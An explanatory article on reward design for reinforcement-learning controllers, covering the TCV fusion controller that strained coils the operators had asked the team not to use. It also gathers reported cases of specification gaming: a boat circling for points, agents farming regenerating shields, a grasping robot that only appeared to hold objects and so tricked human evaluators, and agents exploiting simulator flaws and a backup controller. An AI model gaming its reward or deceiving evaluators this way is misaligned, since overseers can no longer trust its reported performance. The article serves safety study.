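# Reward specification in safety-critical reinforcement learning

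## Rewards, policies and safety limits in learned control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, after each action, and over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that bring the largest total reward. Engineers use this method to produce controllers for drones, robot arms, vehicles and industrial plant. They write a reward function, the formula that calculates the reward at each step, and training finds behaviour that scores well under it. A gap in that formula can therefore lead to behaviour that scores well but injures people or wrecks the machine.

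In an example with invented figures, a delivery cart must cover a 100-metre corridor where people may step out of doorways. At 5 metres per second, the cart takes 20 seconds and hits someone in 1% of runs. At 2.5 metres per second, it takes 40 seconds and hits someone in 0.01% of runs. With a hundred deliveries a day, the cart would hit someone once a day on average at the higher speed and once every hundred days at the lower speed. The designers want prompt deliveries, so they set a reward of minus 1 for every second until the cart reaches the far end. They also want nobody hurt, but they take that for granted and leave it out of the reward.

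### The learning loop

The standard account of reinforcement learning comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, whose chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides time into steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. The cart's state might consist of its position, its speed and the readings of its forward sensors, and its action might be a command to the motor and brakes. Control engineers call the agent the controller, the environment the plant, and the action the control signal. The environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will, even parts inside the machine, such as the cart's motor and sensors, and the calculation of the reward.

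A Markov decision process describes this loop mathematically. It consists of sets of states, actions and rewards, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ and receiving reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the condition that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The cart's position alone is not enough, because a cart at the 50-metre mark may be standing still or moving at full speed. Real machines often don't meet this condition. For example, a person behind a closed door can affect what happens in the next few seconds but doesn't appear in the cart's readings.

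The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes, formally a probability π(a | s) for each action in each state. Adding up the rewards of one run, or episode, gives the return:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Chance affects every run, so training seeks the policy with the largest expected return, meaning the average over all the ways a run could go. Some tasks have no natural end, and there the plain sum could grow without limit. Designers then discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

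G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

When γ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward, and as γ approaches 1, it gives distant rewards more weight. Most algorithms also estimate a value function, the expected return from a given state if the agent follows its policy from there on. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows, so a bad result late in a run lowers the value of the states and actions that led to it.

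Without discounting, the cart's fast run scores minus 20 and its slow run minus 40. With γ at 0.99 and one step per second, the scores are about minus 18.2 and minus 33.1. The fast run scores higher either way, and neither calculation includes the collision rates. An agent that settles on the fast speed of 5 metres per second has therefore learned correctly from its reward.

The cart's reward isn't especially careless either. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the same formula, minus 1 per time step, as a common choice for a robot that has to escape from a maze. One of the chapter's exercises shows why. If the designer gives plus 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, every escape earns exactly 1 however long it takes, so the robot has no incentive to hurry.

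### Simulators, exploration and termination conditions

An agent cannot learn what an action leads to without trying it or something like it. Exploration means trying actions whose results are not yet known, and most methods use some deliberate randomness to do this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the danger with an imaginary cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. This danger exists even when the reward formula is perfect, because the formula gives the agent no warning about an outcome it has never encountered.

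Designers therefore do much of the training in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, trained a racing drone's controller entirely in simulation, in about ten minutes on a workstation, and then flew it on a physical drone without further adjustment, which is called zero-shot transfer. No simulator matches the real machine exactly, so designers often vary the simulator's physical constants during training, which is called domain randomization. For the drone, these constants included air drag and the relation between motor command and thrust. A policy that works across the whole range is more likely to work with the real values. However, this protection covers only what the simulator contains, so the cart would learn nothing about pedestrians from a simulated corridor without them.

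A termination condition is a rule that ends a training run when the machine crosses a stated limit. In pole-balancing, a classic exercise in which a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright, the run ends if the pole tips past a given angle or the cart leaves the track. The rule's effect on the agent's behavior depends on the reward. If the designer gives plus 1 for every step of balance, the agent loses all later rewards when a run ends early, so it learns to stay within the limits. The delivery cart, by contrast, accumulates negative reward over time. If a collision ended its run after 10 seconds, the total would be minus 10, higher than the minus 20 for a fast run without a collision. The designer has to attach a large negative reward to the termination, or the agent can score higher by colliding than by completing the run.

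### What a conventional controller fixes in advance

An engineer who builds a conventional controller decides which actuator does what. On the cart, one control loop might compare the measured speed with a set speed and adjust the motor, a second might steer towards the middle of the corridor, and a separate rule might apply the brakes when a sensor detects an obstacle. The engineer can state and test the purpose of each part. Systems for fast robots usually separate planning from control. One program computes a path or a timed trajectory, and another keeps the machine on it. Song and colleagues note that engineers favour this division partly because they can interpret each component's output.

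A learned controller can replace the whole arrangement with a single policy that turns all the measurements into all the commands. The policy learns during training how to divide the work among the actuators. Designers who work this way often choose a loosely specified reward, which defines the goal but not how to reach it. Degrave, Felici and colleagues, who trained a controller for fusion plasma, recommend this approach in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022). Textbooks give similar advice. A designer should reward a chess program for winning and never for capturing pieces, since a program rewarded for captures may learn to take pieces even if it loses the game.

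The argument for loose rewards is that a rule about how to act may exclude better solutions. Drone racing, where the task is to fly through a series of gates in order as fast as possible, provides good evidence for this. Song and colleagues compared three controllers that differ in how much the designer fixes beforehand. Trajectory tracking fixes the path and the timing, while contouring control fixes a reference path but not the timing. The learned policy had no fixed path or timing, only a reward for progress towards the next gate. The team tested all three in the simple simulator used to design them, in a more realistic simulator, and on a real drone.

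| Share of successful flights | Path and timing fixed | Path fixed, timing free | Reward for gate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 44% | 76% | 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% | 85% |

In the simple simulator, the tightly planned controller was the fastest when it finished, at 4.92 seconds a lap against 5.14 for the learned policy. Its plan used all the available thrust at every moment, leaving none to correct errors. On the real drone, it crashed immediately after launch.

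The table doesn't show why the learned policy did better, because the first two controllers differed from it in optimization method as well as objective. Two further experiments in simulation showed that the objective made the difference. In the first, the learning algorithm and the conventional optimizer both had to follow the planned trajectory. The learning algorithm followed it less closely, so it was not the better optimizer. In the second, the team used the same learning algorithm to train two policies without domain randomization, one to follow the trajectory and one to make progress through the gates. Both policies flew well in the simple simulator, but in the realistic one the trajectory-following policy failed, while the gate-progress policy passed every gate.

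That result carries over to safety-critical machines only in part. An 85% success rate is impressive for a racing drone but would be unacceptable for a cart among pedestrians. Earlier researchers had got trajectory tracking to finish every flight on real hardware by capping thrust below the drone's maximum, but laps took 6.12 seconds, compared with 5.35 for the learned policy. (On a later, more powerful drone, a learned policy completed all 15 test laps.) A restrictive rule can be worthwhile when avoiding a crash matters more than saving a second.

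The drone's reward also included more than gate progress. At each step, it was the reduction in distance to the centre of the next gate, minus a small penalty for rapid rotation. The designers did not specify a route, but they added 10 points for finishing and subtracted 10 for a collision. As a result, the learned value function gave low values to positions near the edge of a gate, although nobody had written a rule about keeping clear of it.

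A reward given only for completing the task may be so rare early in training that the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add terms that reward partial progress, which speed up learning but can also pull the policy away from the goal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual way of handling this trade-off, which is to propose a reward, train a policy, look at what it does, revise the reward, and repeat. Language models now often write the candidate reward formulas. In one run on a simulated button-pressing task, a model wrote eight formulas, and the researchers trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst never pressed it.

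### Three faults in a written reward

The designers' true objective is everything they want, including the limits they take for granted. The formula they write is a proxy reward for that objective. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, explain that designers use a proxy because it is easier to measure or to optimize. A policy may score well on the proxy in a way that fails the true objective, which researchers call reward hacking, reward gaming or specification gaming. This requires no intent to cheat. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified when the policy the agent finds for it does not meet the user's expectations. By that definition, a formula has to be judged together with the machine that uses it, because the same formula may be harmless with one machine and dangerous with another that has more ways to score.

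The cart's reward **omits a limit**. Amodei and colleagues explained this fault with a robot whose reward covers only moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because a reward for one aspect of the surroundings implicitly gives no weight to the rest. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a more recent case, in which a simulated robot scratches an itch on a patient's arm. The policy earned at least 75% of the benchmark's standard reward, yet at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. It scored poorly on a separate reward for human preferences, but it did not need that reward to score well on the task.

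In a second kind of fault, the formula includes everything the designers care about but has **wrongly weighted terms**. Pan and colleagues give the example of a traffic controller whose true objective combines short commutes with gentle acceleration, which keeps carbon emissions down. If the designer gives acceleration too little weight, the controller will shorten commutes through harder acceleration, producing more emissions than anyone wanted. The cart's designers would make this mistake if they subtracted so little for each collision that saving 20 seconds still outweighed it.

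A reward may also use **a measurable stand-in for the goal**. A traffic authority that wants less congestion might measure average vehicle speed instead of average commuting time. The two usually improve together, but a controller can raise average speed without shortening commutes. Similarly, if the cart's designers rewarded average speed, a cart that shuttled back and forth at 5 metres per second would receive the maximum reward without delivering anything.

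These faults overlap. An omitted limit is arithmetically the same as a term with a weight of zero, and Pan and colleagues classify one reward that ignores a cost altogether as a stand-in. They also have a category called scope, for rewards that measure the right thing over too small an area. Their example is a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets, which amounts to an omitted limit for the people on those streets.

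The distinction still matters in practice because a wrong weight is easier for designers to find than an omitted limit. Reviewers can question a weight in the formula and testers can vary it, but nothing in the formula shows that a limit is missing. Once designers have thought of a danger, they can subtract a safety penalty from the reward, limit the expected harm, or add a shield that blocks unsafe commands before they reach the motors. Amodei and colleagues doubted that designers could get far by listing dangers one at a time, because the robot that avoids breaking the vase might still short out a socket or damage a wall.

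## A field report: controlling fusion plasma with a loosely specified reward

In Lausanne, researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a policy on a loosely specified reward and let it run an expensive fusion machine. The policy controlled the plasma accurately and did several useful things that nobody had requested. But in one experiment, a controller used some coils in a way that the machine's operators asked the team not to repeat.

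### The machine and its 19 coil circuits

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields confine a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Researchers build tokamaks hoping to generate power from nuclear fusion. A plasma that touches the wall loses its heat and can damage the vessel, so a controller has to keep adjusting the magnetic field. The machine in Lausanne, the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), has a vessel 1.5 metres high and about half a metre wide. Physicists use it to study how a plasma's shape affects how stable it is and how well it holds heat, so they also need the controller to produce unusual shapes.

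*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) lists TCV's 19 coil circuits by type. Two are ohmic circuits, which usually drive the electric current through the plasma. Sixteen are poloidal field coils, which shape and position the plasma, and the last is a circuit inside the vessel for vertical control.

Engineers normally start by calculating the coil currents and voltages that a given plasma should need. They then add separate feedback loops for the plasma's vertical position, horizontal position and current, and tune the loops so they don't interfere with one another. An outer loop often corrects the plasma's shape, which another program estimates from magnetic measurements. Engineers have to repeat much of this work for each new shape.

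Degrave and colleagues replaced the whole arrangement with a single neural network. It takes in 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and the targets for that moment, and sends a voltage command to every circuit 10,000 times a second. It has to finish each calculation within 50 microseconds, half the length of a control cycle. A conventional controller still creates the plasma and hands control to the network at a preset moment.

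Experiments on TCV last only a second or two, and the team could not run many of them. Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, said on the podcast *TalkRL* that a test might leave time for two or three more attempts that day, followed by a week's wait. The team therefore trained the policy entirely in a simulator, usually with 5,000 copies running in parallel for one to three days. The simulator calculated the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma, and used them to calculate the plasma's shape. The team applied domain randomization to properties that the controller cannot measure directly, such as the plasma's electrical resistance. The finished policy then ran on TCV without further adjustment.

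### From errors to a single reward

The designer starts with a list of targets, such as a plasma current of 150 kiloamperes and 32 points through which the plasma's edge should pass. At each step, the training program compares the simulated plasma with each target and converts the error into a score from 0 to 1. Tracey and colleagues, who later refined the controller, describe one such conversion. The designer chooses a "good" error, which earns the full score, and a "bad" error, which earns 0.1:

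x = (error − good) / (bad − good)

score = 2 / (1 + 19ˣ), up to a maximum of 1

An error halfway between the two scores 0.37. Beyond the bad error, the score keeps falling towards 0 but never reaches it. An untrained policy makes large errors, so this allows even a small improvement to raise its score.

The program then combines the scores into one reward, in such a way that the worst score counts most. One formula for this is a "smooth maximum":

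reward = Σ wᵢ sᵢ exp(α sᵢ) / Σ wᵢ exp(α sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is a score and wᵢ is its weight. The more negative α is, the more the worst score dominates. Suppose a policy scores 0.9 for plasma current and 0.1 for shape, with equal weights. A plain average would be 0.5, but with α at −5 the reward is only 0.11. Raising the shape score to 0.2 almost doubles the reward, to 0.22. Raising the current score to 1 instead lowers the reward very slightly, an unintended incentive in the formula itself. Degrave and colleagues used either a smooth maximum or a geometric mean, which also favours improving the worst score.

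They scaled the result so that one second of perfect control earns 100 points. If the simulation meets a termination condition, the run ends and the agent receives a large negative reward. These conditions include limits on the coil current and on the edge safety factor, which measures how the magnetic field lines wind around the ring near the plasma's edge. Apart from this penalty, scores are never negative, so the agent also loses the points it could have earned later in the run, as in pole-balancing.

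Degrave and colleagues write that a well-designed reward is "minimally specified", though its formula can still be long. According to Tracey and colleagues, the reward for one elongated plasma included terms for the coils as well as the plasma's current and shape. Riedmiller says the team also tuned the final rewards by hand, for example by trading accuracy at one point on the plasma's edge against accuracy at another.

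### Useful behaviour that nobody requested

In the first full test, the team wanted to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the shape within 2 centimetres. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. With only minor changes to the reward, the same method also produced several plasma shapes that fusion researchers are studying.

A plasma's elongation is the ratio of its height to its width. A tall plasma holds heat better than a round one, but any small movement up or down grows rapidly unless the controller corrects it. When the team specified only the plasma's position and current, the policy unexpectedly produced a plasma of low elongation, which doesn't have this instability. The result was welcome because the team had no particular shape in mind. If they had wanted a tall plasma but forgotten to specify it, the same reward would have produced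 a rounder one that held heat less well.

Conventional controllers typically reserve the ohmic coils for driving the plasma current and the poloidal field coils for shaping the plasma. The learned policy instead drove the current with a mixture of both, and changed the mixture during the experiment. Degrave and colleagues present this as a sign of what learned controllers might be able to do.

In their most unusual experiment, Degrave and colleagues produced two separate plasmas, or "droplets", in the vessel at once. The reward covered the position of each droplet and a steady rise in its current, and the policy was free to choose the droplets' shapes. The policy kept both droplets stable for the full 200-millisecond test. The researchers think existing methods could probably have done the same, but only after much work on calculated currents, real-time estimators and tuning. The experiment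 is therefore better evidence that a loose reward saves effort than that it makes otherwise impossible results achievable.

### The strained coils

Riedmiller told Chauhan about another surprise, which Degrave and colleagues leave out of their article. In one experiment, the controller kept the plasma stable with the help of coils that "have a different purpose". This astonished the Lausanne staff, but it put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Riedmiller says that someone designing a conventional controller would never have used the coils that way, because the people who ran the machine knew it was mechanically unwise. The designers of the learned controller didn't know this. The Lausanne staff asked them not to use the strategy again because they feared it would eventually break something. Riedmiller doesn't report any damage.

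More training would not have uncovered the problem. The simulator covered voltages, currents and magnetic fields, and Degrave and colleagues describe no calculation of the mechanical load on the coils. If neither the simulator nor the reward included that load, two policies that controlled the plasma equally well would have scored the same, even if one strained the machine more. As with the delivery cart, the reward omitted a limit. People in the same collaboration knew about the limit, but that knowledge had never reached the people who wrote the reward.

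Riedmiller says only that the team fixed this by adding a constraint against using the coils in that way, and that the controller then found a different policy. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such anecdotes, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write more specifically that the team removed the coils from the action space (the set of commands available to the agent) and retrained the agent. They contacted some of the researchers whose stories they tell, so they may have learned this directly. Their version needs a little caution, though, because it attributes to Riedmiller a remark that Chauhan makes in the transcript.

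Removing a coil from the action space is more reliable than penalizing its use, because the agent then cannot misuse the coil at all. A penalty works only if it outweighs what the agent gains. Removal also prevents any harmless use of the coil, but on TCV this loss was evidently small, because the retrained policy still controlled the plasma.

Riedmiller does not name the coils in this episode, so they may not be the ohmic and poloidal field coils whose mixed use the article praises. Both cases involve coils doing unusual work, but that is not enough to show that the coils are the same. If they are, the article praises a behaviour that the operators had asked the team to stop, which is too serious a charge to make on a guess.

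The episode shows that the problem can occur on real hardware, even when experienced designers work alongside the people who run the machine, but not how often it happens. Riedmiller was recalling events in an interview and gave no measurement of the strain or details of the reward used that day. No one ran a comparison in which a stricter reward prevented the behaviour. The same freedom that let the controller use the wrong coils also led to the low-elongation plasma, so we can't conclude from this case whether loose rewards do more harm than good.

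### Learned-region avoidance

Degrave and colleagues did have a method for known dangers. Their "learned-region avoidance" uses extra reward terms and termination conditions to keep the policy out of certain states. They developed it mainly for regions where they knew the simulator's physics was poor. A policy that relied on such a region might score well in training and then fail on the real machine.

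They also used it against a fault in TCV's power supplies. When the current in a coil changes direction and the controller requests too little voltage, the supply can stick and deliver no current for some time. The team added a reward term that discouraged coil currents near zero. A current must pass through zero to reverse, so the policy learned to apply more voltage at that moment and get through quickly. Another added term led the policy to avoid creating unwanted X-points, where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma falls to zero.

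The sticking supplies and the strained coils were hardware problems that the simulator didn't reproduce by itself. The team could write a term for the sticking supplies because they knew about them in advance, but they learned of the strained coils only after a policy had run on the machine. Learned-region avoidance therefore depends on a list of dangers, which Amodei and colleagues doubted anyone could complete.

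### Rewards and limits on later tokamaks

Later teams have divided the work between rewards and other limits differently. Tracey and colleagues stayed with TCV. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) used DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, as did Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) in their work. Two teams used EXL-50U, a compact tokamak in China. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) controlled the plasma's current and position in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) controlled only its height in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*.

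| Machine and year | What the agent commands | What earns reward | Limits outside the reward formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, 2023 | All 19 coil circuits | Scores from 0 to 1, with the worst counting most | Training run ends in abnormal conditions |
| DIII-D, 2024 | Total heating-beam power and one aspect of plasma shape | Plasma pressure, while the predicted risk of instability is below a threshold | Other settings fixed; minimum beam power |
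| DIII-D, 2025 | 18 shaping coils | Scores for the plasma's edge, centre and X-point, with the worst counting most | Training run ends at an error of 16 cm |
| EXL-50U, 2026 (current and position) | Central coil and five pairs of outer coils | Scores for current, horizontal position and vertical position | Fast vertical coils left to a conventional controller; voltage range |
| EXL-50U, 2026 (height) | Voltage of the fast vertical coils | Any reduction in vertical error | Range of ±180 volts; training run ends at 5 cm; fixed period of control |

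Tracey and colleagues tested a stricter reward by setting the threshold for a good error to zero and halving the threshold for a bad one. On the simple task of holding a plasma still, this cut the average error in the plasma's edge from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres in simulation. They then tried the same thresholds on a "snowflake" plasma, which requires the policy to bring two X-points close together. Using the strict thresholds from the start of training raised the error in the X-points' position from 0.67 to 1.20 centimetres, and most policies never formed the snowflake properly. The agent received almost no reward until the second X-point was nearly in place, so it had little to learn from. Training with loose thresholds first and strict ones afterwards reduced the error to 0.29 centimetres.

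Tracey and colleagues concede that "reward function design is an art", and these gains carried over to the real machine only in part. On the simple task, the policy with the strict reward did better in simulation but had a larger error on TCV, 0.86 centimetres against 0.70 for one with the ordinary reward. A snowflake policy trained for accuracy placed the X-points with an error of 1.74 centimetres, down from 3.66 for its 2022 predecessor, but it lost control of the plasma 0.58 seconds after taking over. Each figure comes from a single experiment, so chance may account for some of the differences.

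They also foresaw a way for the agent to exploit their training method. To save time, they split the simulated experiment into shorter pieces, each starting with freshly calculated coil currents. An agent could therefore have driven the coils hard at the end of a piece without facing the consequences. They had some simulators run the whole experiment, and the problem did not appear in simulation or on TCV.

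**A limit inside the reward.** Seo and colleagues wanted high plasma pressure without a tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect. This is the leading cause of disruptions, the sudden losses of plasma that can damage a tokamak. A neural network trained on earlier experiments predicted the risk of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead, as a number T between 0 and 1. With β for the plasma's normalized pressure and k for the highest acceptable risk, the reward was:

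R = β if T is below k

R = k − T otherwise

Suppose k is 0.5 and the pressure is 2.3. A predicted risk of 0.49 earns 2.3 points, and a risk of 0.51 earns −0.01. The agent loses the entire reward for pressure as soon as the predicted risk crosses the threshold, so it learns to prioritize staying below the threshold over raising the pressure.

The team tried three thresholds on DIII-D, with one experiment each. The controllers with k at 0.5 and 0.7 kept the plasma going until the planned end, although with k at 0.7 the risk climbed to about 0.7 and never came back down. The most cautious controller, with k at 0.2, ended in a disruption. The prediction network could detect the instability 300 milliseconds beforehand, and the controller tried to reduce the beam power to avoid the disruption, but the power was already at a minimum that the operators had set to keep the plasma in a mode that holds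 heat well. The team had left that minimum out of the training, so the agent had never learned to work within it. This differs from the problem on TCV, where the designers had missed a limit that would have protected the machine.

The agent in that experiment commanded only two quantities. Seo and colleagues fixed the others to preserve the conditions planned for ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France. On EXL-50U, Guo and colleagues kept the fast vertical coils out of the action space because their policy was too slow to operate them. They also applied the same voltage to both coils of each symmetrical pair and converted the agent's output into voltages that the power supplies could deliver. Whatever the reward, their policy cannot use a pair of coils unevenly or apply a voltage the supplies can't deliver. Both teams made these choices for practical reasons, but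 the restrictions also remove many ways of misusing the machine.

Xing and colleagues gave their agent control of only the fast vertical coils. At each step, the reward is the previous distance from the target height minus the new one. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever happens in between. Discounting gives the agent a reason to correct an error early.

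This reward formula does not discourage heavy use of the coils, but the policy still used less voltage than the conventional controller in simulation and in seven representative experiments. It usually held the plasma to within 1 to 5 millimetres. A designer who needs low coil use would be unwise to rely on the same formula to produce it on another machine.

A well-chosen reward cannot make up for training conditions that differ too much from the experiment. Subbotin and colleagues rewarded their agent for keeping the plasma's edge, centre and X-point close to their targets. In one DIII-D test, the controller held the centre in place, but the edge moved much closer to the wall. The plasma's pressure was higher than in the reference case, and the controller produced 15% less total current in the shaping coils. The reward penalized a misplaced edge, but the controller failed because the simulated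 plasmas in its training had cooled during each run. The team later trained controllers with steadier pressure, and these kept the overall shape error to about 1.5 centimetres.

Degrave and colleagues do not guarantee that their policies will avoid disruptions. They recommend a separate protection layer, such as a simpler backup controller or an interlock that shuts the experiment down, for any tokamak that cannot tolerate certain disruptions. On EXL-50U, where 38% of 251 recent experiments ended in a disruption, Xing and colleagues let the learned policy act only during a set period and then returned control to the conventional system. Subbotin and colleagues propose a stricter rule for future power plants. Operators would define a narrow range of normal operation, and the machine's protection system would treat any departure from it as a failure.

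## Other reported cases of gamed rewards and unintended exploration

The strained coils on TCV are one of the 26 anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way*, for which Dharna and colleagues asked researchers how their AI systems had surprised them. Ten of the anecdotes were already public. Most of the systems played games or ran in simulators, where a bad action hurt nobody. The cases are still useful to designers of real machines, because the researchers could usually find the flaw that their systems had learned to exploit, whether it was in the score, the simulator, or what a human evaluator could see.

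### Points that an agent can collect again

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

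The score was a measurable stand-in for winning, and it failed because the agent could earn the same points repeatedly. Suppose completing the course earns 1,000 points and each turn around the lagoon earns 30. Without discounting, the circling boat is ahead after 34 turns, and its lead keeps growing until the run ends. Song and colleagues' reward for gate progress doesn't have this weakness, because a drone that circles without passing a gate loses as much reward moving away from the gate as it gains moving toward it.

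A similar fault appeared in a research benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded teams of agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, but some shields regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents let these shields recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying the units. Amodei and colleagues had imagined a household robot that makes more messes because it earns a reward for each one it cleans up. An industrial controller that earned points for every alarm it cleared would have the same incentive to cause alarms.

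The layout of the CoastRunners course mattered as well as the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the course had lacked a lagoon or the targets had been elsewhere.

### What the evaluator can see

OpenAI suggested that a small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Six months later, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a method that uses such feedback. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and chooses the better one. A program finds a reward function that best explains the person's choices, and the agent trains on that function. The person then judges more pairs of clips, which the program selects because its predictions of the better clip are least certain. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took a person less than an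 hour.

In another simulated task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Evaluators preferred clips in which the claw seemed to hold the object, so training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

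Human feedback can therefore supply a missing limit only if the evaluator can tell when the agent has crossed it. Anyone watching the boat could see that it was on fire, but someone comparing pictures of the plasma in TCV would not have seen the strain on the coils.

### Errors in the simulator

A reward can describe the goal correctly and still produce a useless policy if the simulator allows something the real world does not. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and -1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite.

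Dharna and colleagues report that the first version had no boundary. The hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it forever. The team then enclosed the play area and subtracted 10 points from agents that went too far outside.

In the enclosed version, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes after about 25 million runs. The seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps after about 100 million, and by about 110 million the hiders were locking the ramps in place at the edge of the area. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million runs the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then riding the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent gripping it.

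A test that ended after 110 million runs, when the hiders had learned to lock the ramps, would have missed this fault. The trick would fail on a real robot, and the failure could cause an accident if the robot relied on the trick to stop or to avoid someone.

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network on 10,000 runs of random play to imitate a scene from the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They then trained a controller entirely inside the network's predictions and tested it in the real game. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100. They repeated the training and testing with different amounts of randomness in the predictions, a setting called temperature.

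| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, so the two policies with almost perfect scores in training had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned model never fired, whatever the controller did. In other early experiments, the controller exploited the model by moving in ways that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed.

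The model had learned from random play, so it was unreliable in situations that such play rarely reached. Its errors could raise or lower the controller's score, and training favoured behaviour that exploited the errors that raised it. More randomness made these errors harder to exploit, much as domain randomization does, but too much made the task hard to learn well. The tearing-instability controller on DIII-D also depended on a neural network's predictions. In principle, such a controller could raise its score by steering towards plasmas for which the network underestimates the risk.

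Agents can also exploit the software around a simulator. In early experiments with the StarCraft benchmark, rewards rose as expected, but the agents had learned only to run out of the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well. Jakob Foerster, who described this to Dharna and colleagues, says the team noticed only when they looked at the agents' behaviour. Machines with a backup controller could have the same problem. If the agent keeps earning reward while the backup is in control, it may learn to trigger the backup.

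Training on real hardware avoids simulator errors, but it exposes the learning process to physical effects that nobody has modelled. In a 2002 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a physical circuit as a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal. The scoring formula rewarded any measurable output, even noise, as a first step, and it assessed steadiness over samples of only 2 milliseconds. The best circuit earned a nearly perfect score by working as a radio receiver, amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory instead of generating its own.

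### How an agent comes to visit a state

An agent poses risks during training as well as afterward, because it visits many states while it learns. A policy for continuous commands, such as a motor speed, usually outputs an average command and a spread, and the training program samples the actual command from that distribution. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) note in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* that proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm, normally shrinks the spread as training goes on. The policy becomes more consistent but explores less.

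This kind of noise keeps the agent close to what it already does. Suppose the delivery cart's average command is 5 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent will try 2.5 metres per second or less about once in 3.5 million commands, so it is unlikely to discover the safer speed by chance. But if the policy drives the cart close to a wall, the same noise may push it into the wall many times.

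Noise is also a poor way to find a rare reward. *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game often used to test exploration, gives points only after long sequences of correct moves. *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) describes the chance that a random sequence earns any reward as extremely low. If a task required 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, random play would succeed about once in a trillion attempts.

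Designers therefore often add a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

total reward = task reward + β × novelty bonus

Here β is the weight given to the bonus. One common bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the state. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. Another method trains a second network to predict what the agent will observe next and uses the prediction error as the bonus. Familiar places become predictable, so their bonus should shrink and the agent should move on.

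The prediction error doesn't shrink if the observations are random. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a television that changes channels at random. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put such a television in a simulated maze and confirmed that randomness can be a problem for agents with this bonus. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains the problem as reward hacking. The prediction error is a proxy for how much the agent can learn from a state, and watching the television earns a high bonus but teaches the agent nothing.

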